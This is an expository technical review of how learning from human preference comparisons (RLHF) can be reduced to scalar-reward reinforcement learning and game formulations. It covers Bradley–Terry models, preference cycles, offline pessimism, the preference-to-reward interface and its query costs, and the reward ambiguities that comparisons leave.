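# Reducing learning from general preferences to scalar-reward reinforcement learning and adversarial games

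## Preferences, rewards and what a reduction must preserve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on comparisons. A rater picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of behaviour that raters pick. Researchers have used RLHF on robots and video games, and it is a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant. Most reinforcement learning theory, however, assumes that each action receives a numerical reward and that the aim is to maximise the total.

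A reduction turns a problem about comparisons into a problem about rewards, runs an existing algorithm on it, and converts the result into an answer to the original problem. The most common approach is to assume that every comparison reflects a hidden reward and try to recover it. But raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no hidden reward fits those preferences. In such cases, theorists use the probability of winning against an opponent as the reward, or set up a game between two policies. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, observe that anyone who knows the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, so comparisons arguably carry less information than rewards do, though how much this matters depends on the reduction.

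### The decision problem and the comparison oracle

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities for each next state, given the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, and its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory (τ). A policy (π) is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. In medical treatment, the state would be the patient's condition, the action a dose, and the policy a plan for adjusting the dose as the condition changes. When rewards are available, the value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable value.

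For a language model the problem usually shrinks to one step. The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the episode ends there, so that a trajectory is simply one response. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response. (One can also treat every word fragment as a separate action. The states then form a branching tree, and the size of that tree matters for the data requirements below.)

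Preference-based learning keeps the environment but replaces the reward with a comparison oracle, which models the rater. The oracle takes two trajectories and returns one bit indicating which won. Wang and colleagues require that both trajectories be generated by the algorithm, because people may be unable to judge artificial inputs such as random pixels. The oracle is noisy, so it can give different answers for the same pair. Its behaviour is therefore described by a preference function, P(a ≻ b), the probability that a rater prefers a to b.

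Game-theoretic work often uses a signed form of the preference function. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as ℓ(a, b) = 2P(a ≻ b) − 1. A response that wins 75% of the time scores 0.5, and a tie scores 0. Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so one side's gain equals the other's loss.

### Utility-based and general preferences

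A preference is utility-based if a hidden reward r produces it through the formula P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)). The link function σ is an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The usual choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Under that model, an option with a reward advantage of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with an advantage of 2 wins about 88%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to raters' choices and then fine-tune the language model to score highly on it.

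The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the two reward differences add up, so a must beat c 88% of the time. For ten responses, nine independent reward differences determine all 45 pairwise probabilities.

A general preference is any preference function, whether or not it comes from a reward. Liu and colleagues give the classic example of a preference that no reward can match, the Condorcet paradox. One third of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, one third rank them b, c, a, and one third rank them c, a, b. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

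Suppose a reward r explained these majorities. Since σ is increasing and σ(0) = ½, a win rate above one half for a over b requires r(a) > r(b). The other two majorities require r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a). Together, these give r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about Bradley–Terry rewards for prompts and responses. The argument applies to any increasing link with σ(0) = ½, not just the logistic curve.

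Liu and colleagues also prove a converse. If there are no ties, a reward that ranks the majority's choice higher in each pair exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle, and any cycle longer than three contains a cycle of three. Reproducing the preference probabilities is harder than reproducing the ranking. For example, a might beat b and b might beat c 73% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time. There is no cycle, and a reward with r(a) > r(b) > r(c) gets every majority right, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits these probabilities.

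Without a reward, "the optimal policy" has no obvious meaning. The usual replacement is the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

### Where cycles come from

The best-known evidence that one person's choices can cycle comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same odds, so he expected students to ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize. The odds at the two ends of the range were plainly different, so he expected students to choose the safer gamble when comparing those two. Anyone who follows both habits will choose in a cycle. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and gave each of them every pair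 twenty times. Six of the eight made majority choices that violated transitivity, five of them at the 5% significance level. The experiment shows that stable cycles can occur, but not how common they are, because Tversky selected his subjects.

Later researchers have disputed even that. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed Tversky's data along with more than twenty other studies and found that most of the data fit people who have a consistent ranking at each moment but change rankings over time. They give the example of an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to that day's classroom. Over the term, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. However, Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably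 intransitive preferences*, report that with specially designed lotteries a cycle can be the most common pattern, even after they allow for such explanations.

The dispute matters less for a learning algorithm, which has access only to P. The adviser's P contains a cycle even though each of her choices was sensible. Pooling many raters, as any large training effort does, can produce cycles in the same way. These cycles are limited in strength because mixtures of consistent rankings satisfy P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ c) − P(a ≻ c) ≤ 1, so the win rates in a symmetric three-way cycle cannot exceed two thirds. A cycle in which each option always beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, must have some other source.

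Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that, with three responses, about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings make the pooled preferences cycle. If at least three raters draw their rankings at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, which approaches 1 as n grows. A bound of the same form holds when some responses are moderately more likely to rank high. A cycle among poor responses would do little harm if a single response beat all the others, but in the same model the chance that such a response exists shrinks to zero as n grows. Real raters agree far more than random rankings do, at least on factual questions, so these results show a risk of cycles but don't predict how often they occur in practice.

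Language models now often do the rating, and their choices show similar structure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and in nearly every case ruled out a single ranking plus independent noise. They tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A violation rules out Bradley–Terry but does not always imply a cycle. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did, which is the pooling effect within a single rater.

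### What a reduction consists of

Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, describe a learning reduction as a procedure that transforms complex examples into simpler ones, runs a learning algorithm on those, and transforms its predictions back. Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, give a formal version with three parts:

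- a map that takes each example of the original problem to an example of the new one;
- a map that takes each solution of the new problem back to a solution of the original;
- a guarantee that any solution within α of the best on the new problem comes back as a solution within β of the best on the original.

In preference learning, the inward map turns comparisons into reward labels. The outward map is often trivial, since a policy learned from the labels can be used in the original problem unchanged. Most of the work is in proving that a policy that does well on the labels also does well under the original preferences.

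Because raters are noisy, a useful guarantee has to be stated in terms of excess loss, the gap between what the algorithm achieved and the best that anyone could achieve. Beygelzimer and colleagues use the example of sorting items into k classes by training k separate yes-or-no predictors. If those predictors have an average error rate of ε, the combined classifier's error rate is at most (k − 1)ε. That bound is useless when the yes-or-no questions are themselves noisy, since no predictor can then achieve a small ε. Preferences are inherently noisy. If raters favour a over b 60% of the time, the best possible guess at the next answer is wrong 40% of the time. For the classification example with a squared-error loss, the final excess is at most √(2kρ), where ρ is the average excess on the simpler problems, so halving the bound requires cutting ρ to a quarter.

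Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction consistent if a perfect solution to the new problem always yields a perfect solution to the original. The Condorcet cycle shows how a reduction can fail this test. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often gives all three responses the same reward, by symmetry. Every policy is then optimal for the fitted reward, including one that always gives response a, even though a loses to c two thirds of the time.

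A reduction's efficiency needs two separate measures. Wang and colleagues use sample complexity, the number of interactions with the environment, and query complexity, the number of questions put to human raters. A crude reduction that asked for a comparison on every trajectory would keep the sample complexity of the reward-based algorithm. But if that algorithm needed a million trajectories, it would also need at least a million human judgements, and training would pause for each one. Wang and colleagues' theorem for utility-based preferences is a good model of what a reduction should guarantee. It preserves the original algorithm's sample complexity and gives a separate bound on queries that depends on how hard the reward is to learn. It requires the original algorithm to tolerate small errors in its reward labels.

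### Learning from a fixed dataset

All of this changes if the algorithm cannot gather new data. In online learning, the algorithm chooses what to try and observes the result. For a language model, this means sampling new responses during training and having raters compare them. In offline learning, the algorithm has only a fixed dataset of responses generated by some data policy, π_ref. The main difficulty is that π_ref may rarely or never have produced the responses that matter.

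A small example with ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 shows the danger. A dataset holds 500 scored responses to one prompt, 400 of response a and 100 of response b. Response c never appears, but a fitted reward model still assigns it a score by extrapolating from text it resembles. The lower bounds for a and b are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Because there are no scores for c, its lower bound is 0, the minimum possible reward.

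| Response | Times in data | Estimated reward | Lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 400 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| b | 100 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| c | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |

Choosing the highest estimate selects c, the worst of the three, while choosing the highest lower bound selects a. The second rule is called pessimism, which means judging every option by the least favourable value that the data still allow. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that plain averages fail in the same way even without extrapolation, because an option with one or two lucky observations can easily have the highest average and so be chosen.

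Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof that pessimism works. Let L(y) be the lower bound on the reward r(y) of response y, y* the truly best response, and ŷ the response with the highest lower bound. If the bounds are valid, r(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ), and by the choice of ŷ, L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*). The loss r(y*) − r(ŷ) is therefore at most r(y*) − L(y*). This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best response. In the table, the bound is 0.68 − 0.63 = 0.05, however inaccurate the estimate for c.

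Coverage is how well the data represent what a policy would do. The concentrability coefficient measures this as the largest ratio, across responses, of the probability that the policy chooses a response to the probability that π_ref chooses it. If π_ref matches the frequencies in the table, the coefficient is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the policy that always answers a, 5 for the one that always answers b, and infinite for the one that always answers c. With n records, a policy with coefficient C that always gives one response has about n/C relevant observations, so the error in estimating its value shrinks roughly as √(C/n).

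Methods that treat their point estimates as accurate need a bounded concentrability coefficient for every candidate policy, and this condition often can't be met. Jiang and Xie consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With ten actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion paths, and for any dataset, some path has a coefficient of at least ten billion. A language model generating one token at a time produces the same kind of tree, with far more branches at each step. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy concentrability, which means a bounded coefficient for the policy they are compared against. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) bases its theory on this weaker condition, using only the gap between the data policy and an expert policy.

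The idea also applies to problems with many steps. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of each action in each state. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most twice the expected total penalty along the optimal policy's path. But pessimism cannot discover anything new. If the true reward of c were 0.95, the rule would still choose a, and nothing in the dataset could correct that choice. The guarantee is then relative to the best policy that the data cover.

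Comparison data complicate this because each record compares two responses. For general preferences, the usual requirement is unilateral coverage, which means the data must cover the target policy paired with every possible opponent.

### Four questions for any reduction

Evaluating a reduction requires knowing which solution it targets, because the policy with the highest hidden reward, the policy with the highest win rate against a stated opponent and the von Neumann winner can be three different policies for the same raters. It also requires knowing whether the reduction assumes that raters have a hidden reward with a known link function, or only that a preference function exists. Other relevant properties are how many samples and, separately, how many queries the reduction needs, and how much errors in the reward problem grow when its solution is translated back to the preference problem.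 If the data are fixed, we also need to know whether covering one good policy is still enough after the reduction, or whether the data must also cover the behaviour of opponents that the reduction introduces.

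## Recovering a hidden reward from comparisons

If raters' choices reflect a hidden reward, a learner can estimate that reward from comparisons and pass the estimates to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. An early version of this idea concerns bandits, which are single-step decision problems. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms at a time and learns only which one the user preferred. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, show how to solve the dueling problem with algorithms built for the ordinary one.

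### Feeding wins and losses to a bandit algorithm

One of their examples is a search engine that merges the results of two ranking methods and infers from the user's clicks which method did better. Each arm has a hidden average utility between 0 and 1. The link function is linear, with the user picking the right arm with probability (1 + v − u)/2, where u is the left arm's utility and v is the right arm's. An arm whose utility is 0.4 higher is therefore picked 70% of the time.

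In each round, the Doubler algorithm compares a left arm with a right arm. It draws the left arm from a fixed distribution with average utility μ′. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right arm and receives a reward of 1 if that arm wins and 0 if it loses. The average reward for choosing right arm y is then (1 + μ(y) − μ′)/2, where μ(y) is the utility of y. This is a linear function of μ(y), so the best arm is still the best and every gap between arms is halved. Choosing the right arm is therefore an ordinary bandit problem, and the bandit algorithm needs no changes.

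The user sees both arms, so a bad left arm adds to the regret. Doubler therefore changes the distribution of left arms over time. It works in periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on comparisons, restarting the bandit algorithm each period and drawing the left arms from the right arms of the period before. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, Doubler's grows with the square of the logarithm. If the original regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler increases it by only a constant factor.

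A second algorithm, MultiSBM, avoids the extra logarithm when the number of arms is finite by running a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left arm. The simplest scheme, Sparring, runs two bandit algorithms against each other. Ailon and colleagues found that it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated settings, but they could not prove a regret bound for it because each algorithm's rewards change as the other one learns.

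Win rates are a less reliable reward when the link is curved and outcomes are random. Suppose a safe medical treatment always leads to a trajectory with reward 1 more than a comparison trajectory, while a risky treatment leads to 4 more or 1 less with equal probability. The risky treatment has the higher expected advantage, 1.5 against 1, but under the logistic link it wins only 63% of comparisons, while the safe treatment wins 73%. An algorithm that maximised wins would therefore choose the safe treatment, even though its expected reward is lower.

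### The preference-to-reward interface

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting win rates back into reward differences. Their preference-to-reward interface (P2R) sits between a reinforcement learning algorithm and the raters. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, P2R supplies one, and it queries the raters only if earlier comparisons leave that reward uncertain.

P2R needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It also needs to know the link function σ, whose slope must be at least some α > 0 over the whole range of possible reward differences (with an unknown or flat link, even perfect knowledge of the preferences may not identify the best policy). It then works as follows:

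1. Put every candidate reward function in a plausible set B. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed point of comparison.
2. When the learning algorithm submits a trajectory τ, return the stored label if τ already has one.
3. Otherwise, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in B. If all the answers lie within 2ε₀ of each other, return any of them as the label, without asking a rater.
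4. If they disagree by more than that, have raters compare τ with τ₀ m times, and record the fraction of comparisons that τ wins.
5. Invert σ to find the reward difference that best matches this fraction, and return it as the label. With the logistic link, 70 wins out of 100 give a label of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.
6. Remove from B every reward function that fits the raters' labels poorly, meaning that its squared errors on them add up to more than ε₀²/4.

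Each label measures how much better τ is than τ₀, not τ's absolute reward. This subtracts the same constant from every trajectory's reward, so the best policy stays the same.

A kitchen robot's reward might be a weighted sum of the number of dishes it washes and the number it breaks, with unknown weights. In τ₀ the robot does nothing. P2R can estimate the first weight by comparing τ₀ with a run in which the robot washes one dish, and the second by comparing τ₀ with a run in which it breaks one. If those estimates are accurate enough, P2R can label a run with two clean dishes and one broken one without asking raters. Raters then have to judge only about two runs, even though the learning algorithm may need a million.

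The eluder dimension, d, generalises this count. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two candidate rewards can nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ noticeably on that one. If the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, d is about k, up to logarithmic factors. If each state-action pair has its own reward, with S states and A actions, d is about SA.

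### What the interface guarantees

Because P2R's labels are slightly wrong, Wang and colleagues require the learning algorithm to be g(ε)-robust. This means it must still find an ε-optimal policy, with its stated number of samples and probability of success, when every reward label is off by up to g(ε). These errors need not average out to zero, so collecting more data does not remove them.

In tabular problems, which have a small number of states and actions, robustness is easy to achieve. If the reward at each of H steps is off by at most ε/(4H), the total value of any policy is off by at most ε/4. An algorithm that gets within ε/2 of the best policy under the wrong rewards is therefore within ε of the best policy under the true ones.

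By the main theorem, a g(ε)-robust algorithm connected to P2R finds an ε-optimal policy with no extra samples and on the order of d²/(α²g(ε)²) queries to raters, up to logarithmic factors. If the original algorithm fails with probability at most δ, the combination fails with probability at most 2δ.

P2R sends at most d trajectories to raters and collects m comparisons for each, which gives the query bound of dm. Let ε₀ = g(ε)/2. P2R sends a trajectory to raters only when some reward function that fits all the earlier labels is off by more than ε₀ on the new trajectory. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most d times. Choosing m of order d/(α²ε₀²) keeps each label from raters within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth. The squared errors of the true reward function, summed over at most d labels, then stay below ε₀²/4, so P2R never removes it from B. Every label P2R returns is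 therefore within 2ε₀ = g(ε) of the truth, including those it produces without raters.

The proof assumes the m answers are independent. A person shown the same pair again would probably repeat their first answer, so in practice the answers would have to come from different raters.

For tabular problems where raters compare single state-action pairs, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with the existing algorithm UCBVI-BF. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the combination needs H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) queries. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a logistic link, these formulas give about 260 times as many queries as episodes. P2R saves the most human effort when the reward is much simpler than the environment. If three known features determined the reward in the same problem, the S²A² factor in the query formula would fall from 10,000 to about 10, and there would be fewer queries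 than episodes.

Robustness can also require many queries. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm that uses C samples robust to errors of size 1/C, by replacing each reward with a random choice between 2H and −2H whose average equals that reward. Errors that small barely change the probability of any sequence of these values. But putting g(ε) = 1/C into the theorem gives a query bound of d²C²/α², which grows with the square of the number of samples and so defeats much of the purpose of the interface.

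### Building comparisons into the learning algorithm

P2R treats the learning algorithm as a black box. Wang and colleagues also modify a particular algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), to use comparisons directly. The modified algorithm, P-OMLE, keeps a set of reward functions and environment models that explain the data almost as well as the best-fitting ones. In each round, it chooses the policy with the highest value relative to τ₀ under any combination in the set. It then runs that policy, obtains one comparison between the resulting trajectory and τ₀, and updates the set.

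P-OMLE fits reward functions to the individual wins and losses, so it does not need m repeated comparisons to estimate each win rate. Its query bound grows only in proportion to d, while the bound for P2R on top of OMLE grows with d³. However, P-OMLE makes a comparison in every round, so its number of queries also depends on how hard the environment is to learn. P2R may therefore need fewer queries if the reward is simple and the environment is complicated. A small α also increases the number of episodes with P-OMLE, but not with P2R.

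Raters can also rank K trajectories at once. Under a standard model of rankings (Plackett–Luce), Wang and colleagues cut the number of queries by up to a factor of K, though they doubt that a person would rank repeated copies of the same two trajectories independently. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh showed in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency, which earlier analyses had failed to establish.

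### Why the guarantee is limited to online learning

P2R and P-OMLE are online methods, meaning they collect comparisons as they learn. The standard pipeline fits the whole reward model before training the policy, so it needs comparisons that cover everything the policy might later do. Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good existing dataset, collecting those comparisons requires solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

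P2R avoids the extra work because the learning algorithm has to explore anyway. When the algorithm reaches unfamiliar trajectories, the disagreement test picks out those whose rewards are still uncertain, and P2R sends them to raters. With a fixed dataset, the same test could detect uncertain rewards, but no rater could supply the missing comparisons, so offline reward learning needs pessimism instead.

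### The cost of a flat link function

Dividing by α² can make the query bound very large. When one trajectory is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison. The logistic link is steep near zero but almost flat for such large reward differences, so a small error in the measured win rate becomes a large error in the estimated reward.

The table shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate one reward difference to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The fourth column uses the inequality in Wang and colleagues' proof, and the last uses the standard large-sample formula for the error of an estimate.

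| Reward difference | Win rate | Slope of σ | Comparisons, by the proof's bound | Comparisons, by the large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 38,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 33 million | 58,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 720 billion | 8.5 million |

The last column is much smaller because lopsided comparisons are also less noisy. For the logistic link, the variance of a single outcome equals the slope of σ, so the number of comparisons grows with 1/α rather than 1/α², though both grow exponentially.

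This matters most when raters compare whole trajectories. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1, and the slope is never below about 0.197. But the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H. At that difference the slope is about e^(−H), so the factor 1/α² in the query bound is about e^(2H).

A learner that needs only the order of the options can avoid some of this difficulty. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how to rank a fixed set of items correctly, except for pairs whose utilities are nearly equal. When raters rank all the items each time, the task gets easier as the comparisons become more lopsided, because the learner has to find only which item is better, not by how much. The paper's algorithm needs only an upper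 limit on the variance of the noise, not its exact distribution. An ordering is enough to choose the best of several responses, but not to weigh a good outcome against a bad one, as the learner must in the treatment example.

### Comparing against a better opponent

The exponential number of comparisons also depends on which trajectory the learner compares against. τ₀ comes from a random policy, so it is likely to be poor, and any decent trajectory will almost always beat it. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, R − 2 and R. If R is 10 and the learner compares each good response with the worst one, the best response loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second best about once in 3,000, so the learner needs thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If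 it compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a majority of nine comparisons would be right 99.8% of the time.

Li and Yan use this example to prove a lower bound for a family of algorithms that explore optimistically but always compare against a fixed reference policy. If that policy almost always gives the worst response, with probability at least 1/64 the learner's policy stays measurably worse than the best one for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with R. The proof does not cover P2R, which would eventually tell the two good responses apart by repeating each comparison enough times. But P2R also compares everything with one fixed trajectory, and its query bound grows exponentially for the same reason.

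*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor by replacing the opponent as the learner improves. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, starts with a reference policy as the opponent and trains a new policy to win against it as often as possible. The new policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. If the best response is far better than the current opponent's, it wins almost every time, so a policy that wins nearly as often must also be better than the opponent by some fixed amount of reward. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the width of the reward range, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

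At that point, a shortfall in win rate can be converted into a shortfall in reward without an exponential factor. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The algorithm needs on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² samples, where d is now the number of features that determine the preference probabilities. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, so the bound is a clear improvement only for wide reward ranges. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models.

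They also tested the choice of opponent by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human raters. In one version, both responses came from the latest policy, and in the other, one always came from the initial model. After three rounds, the two versions had similar win rates against the initial model, 91% and 89%. But between the second and third rounds, the distribution of rewards barely moved with the fixed opponent, while it changed noticeably in the other version. The theory predicts this, since a policy that already wins almost every comparison learns little from winning more. SE-POPO's practical gain was modest, with a win rate on held-out prompts less than half a percentage point above that of XPO, an earlier exploration method.

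Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail. In another of Li and Yan's examples, one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. An optimistic algorithm keeps choosing the two bad responses because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. But it compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 15%, this continues for exponentially many rounds.

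Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to direct exploration towards whatever is most uncertain relative to the current policy. They study the objective commonly used for language models, which subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends polynomially on the reward range. Earlier methods had regret of order √T but with exponentially large constants. The slower rate matters little at the weights used in practice, because the exponent is about 0.505 for β = 0.02. A bigger limitation is that the bound also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

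Wang and colleagues had conjectured that a local measure could replace the smallest slope anywhere on the link function. These results support the conjecture, but only for single-step problems, where the learner chooses a whole response at once. Chen and colleagues leave the extension to many steps open. Even without a link function, learning from judgments of whole trajectories can require a lot of data, because one overall score does not show which steps earned it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from one numerical score per trajectory can require exponentially more data than learning from a reward at every step. Where whole-trajectory scores are sufficient, though, its algorithm learns as efficiently from comparisons as from scores.

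## What comparisons leave undetermined about a reward

The preference-to-reward interface requires a known link function whose slope is positive everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner cannot simply drop either condition. Without them, two rewards with different best policies can produce exactly the same win rates, so more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish them. Comparisons also leave the reward's zero point unknown, but that rarely matters for choosing a policy.

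### The reward's zero point

As with the interface's labels, adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward changes neither the win rates nor the best policy. Raters of language models usually compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant for each prompt. This is harmless because the model does not choose its prompts. But in a problem with several steps, the learner's actions affect which states it reaches. If raters compared only the immediate rewards of actions in the same state, each state would have its own unknown constant, and the comparisons would not determine which states were worth reaching. Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting point avoids this problem.

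The zero point matters when the goal depends on an absolute level of reward. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study how to maximise one group's reward while guaranteeing a second group an average reward above some threshold. Adding a constant to the second group's reward can make a policy that missed the threshold meet it, without changing the group's preferences, so the threshold makes sense only if someone has fixed the zero point by other means. One alternative is to require a minimum improvement over the reference policy, since the constant cancels in the difference.

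### An unknown link function

Wang and colleagues' example of an unknown link function involves a single decision. Action b always leads to outcome s₂, while action a leads by chance to either s₁ or s₃. Raters prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time, and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time.

The logistic link explains these win rates, and so does a link made of straight lines. This second link has a slope of 1 for reward differences up to 0.3 and a slope of 0.516 beyond that, with negative differences following by symmetry. Each link implies different rewards:

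| | Logistic link | Straight-line link |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of s₁ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of s₂ (value of b) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of s₃ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Value of a, with 39% chance of s₁ and 61% of s₃ (as printed) | −0.515 | −0.105 |
| Value of a, with 61% chance of s₁ and 39% of s₃ (corrected) | −0.024 | +0.005 |

The published proof contains an error. It has action a lead to s₁ with probability 39% and to s₃ with probability 61%, and concludes that the two links favour different actions. With those probabilities, b is better under both links. Swapping the probabilities repairs the proof, because b is then better under the logistic link and a under the other. So a learner that knows every win rate and every transition probability still cannot tell which action is best.

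With the corrected probabilities, a is better if the reward gap between s₁ and s₂ is more than 64% of the gap between s₂ and s₃. The first gap is 61% of the second under the logistic link and 67% under the straight-line link.

If the link σ can be any increasing function, we can infer only that the first gap is smaller than the second, because 70% is less than 80%. So for any chance of s₁ between one half and one, some links make a the better action and others make b better, though the amounts at stake in this example are tiny. With the printed probabilities, the chance of s₁ is below one half, so b is better under every increasing link. Requiring a minimum slope doesn't remove the ambiguity, because both links in the example rise steadily over the whole range of differences that occur.

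### Raters who are never inconsistent

Knowing the link is not enough if raters always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward, however small the difference. The link is then a step function, flat on either side of the jump. Suppose raters prefer s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃, and s₁ to s₃ every time. Action b again leads to s₂, while a now leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability.

Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes fit these preferences perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Action a is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while b is worth 0 under both. Comparing the two actions directly doesn't help, because a wins exactly half the time. With noisy raters, the frequency of inconsistent answers indicates how close two rewards are, but perfect raters' answers don't provide that information.

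The same difficulty arises for language models, with prompts in place of chance outcomes. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, with a model that improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which response is better on each prompt can always select the best model from an arbitrary set. There would be no conflict if one model could give the best response to every prompt, but training often improves some answers and worsens others. In one run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, loss rose on 27% of validation prompts between the start and end of training.

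Whitfill and Slocum also doubt that inconsistency measures strength of preference in real raters. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats the two improvements as about equally large. The objection applies to a model with any link function, because the model still infers how much a difference matters from how reliably raters choose the better option.

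Their solution is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better response. Raters made more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each one took 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That test favours the first model, which was trained on the same kind of label. Raters also did not actually pay, so it is unclear how well the stated amounts measure importance.

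### Winning more often and earning more

When outcomes are random, a learner that looks for the policy that wins most often, instead of recovering the reward, may choose one with a lower expected reward, as with the two medical treatments. In the corrected example, a beats b with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, but b has the higher expected reward under the logistic link.

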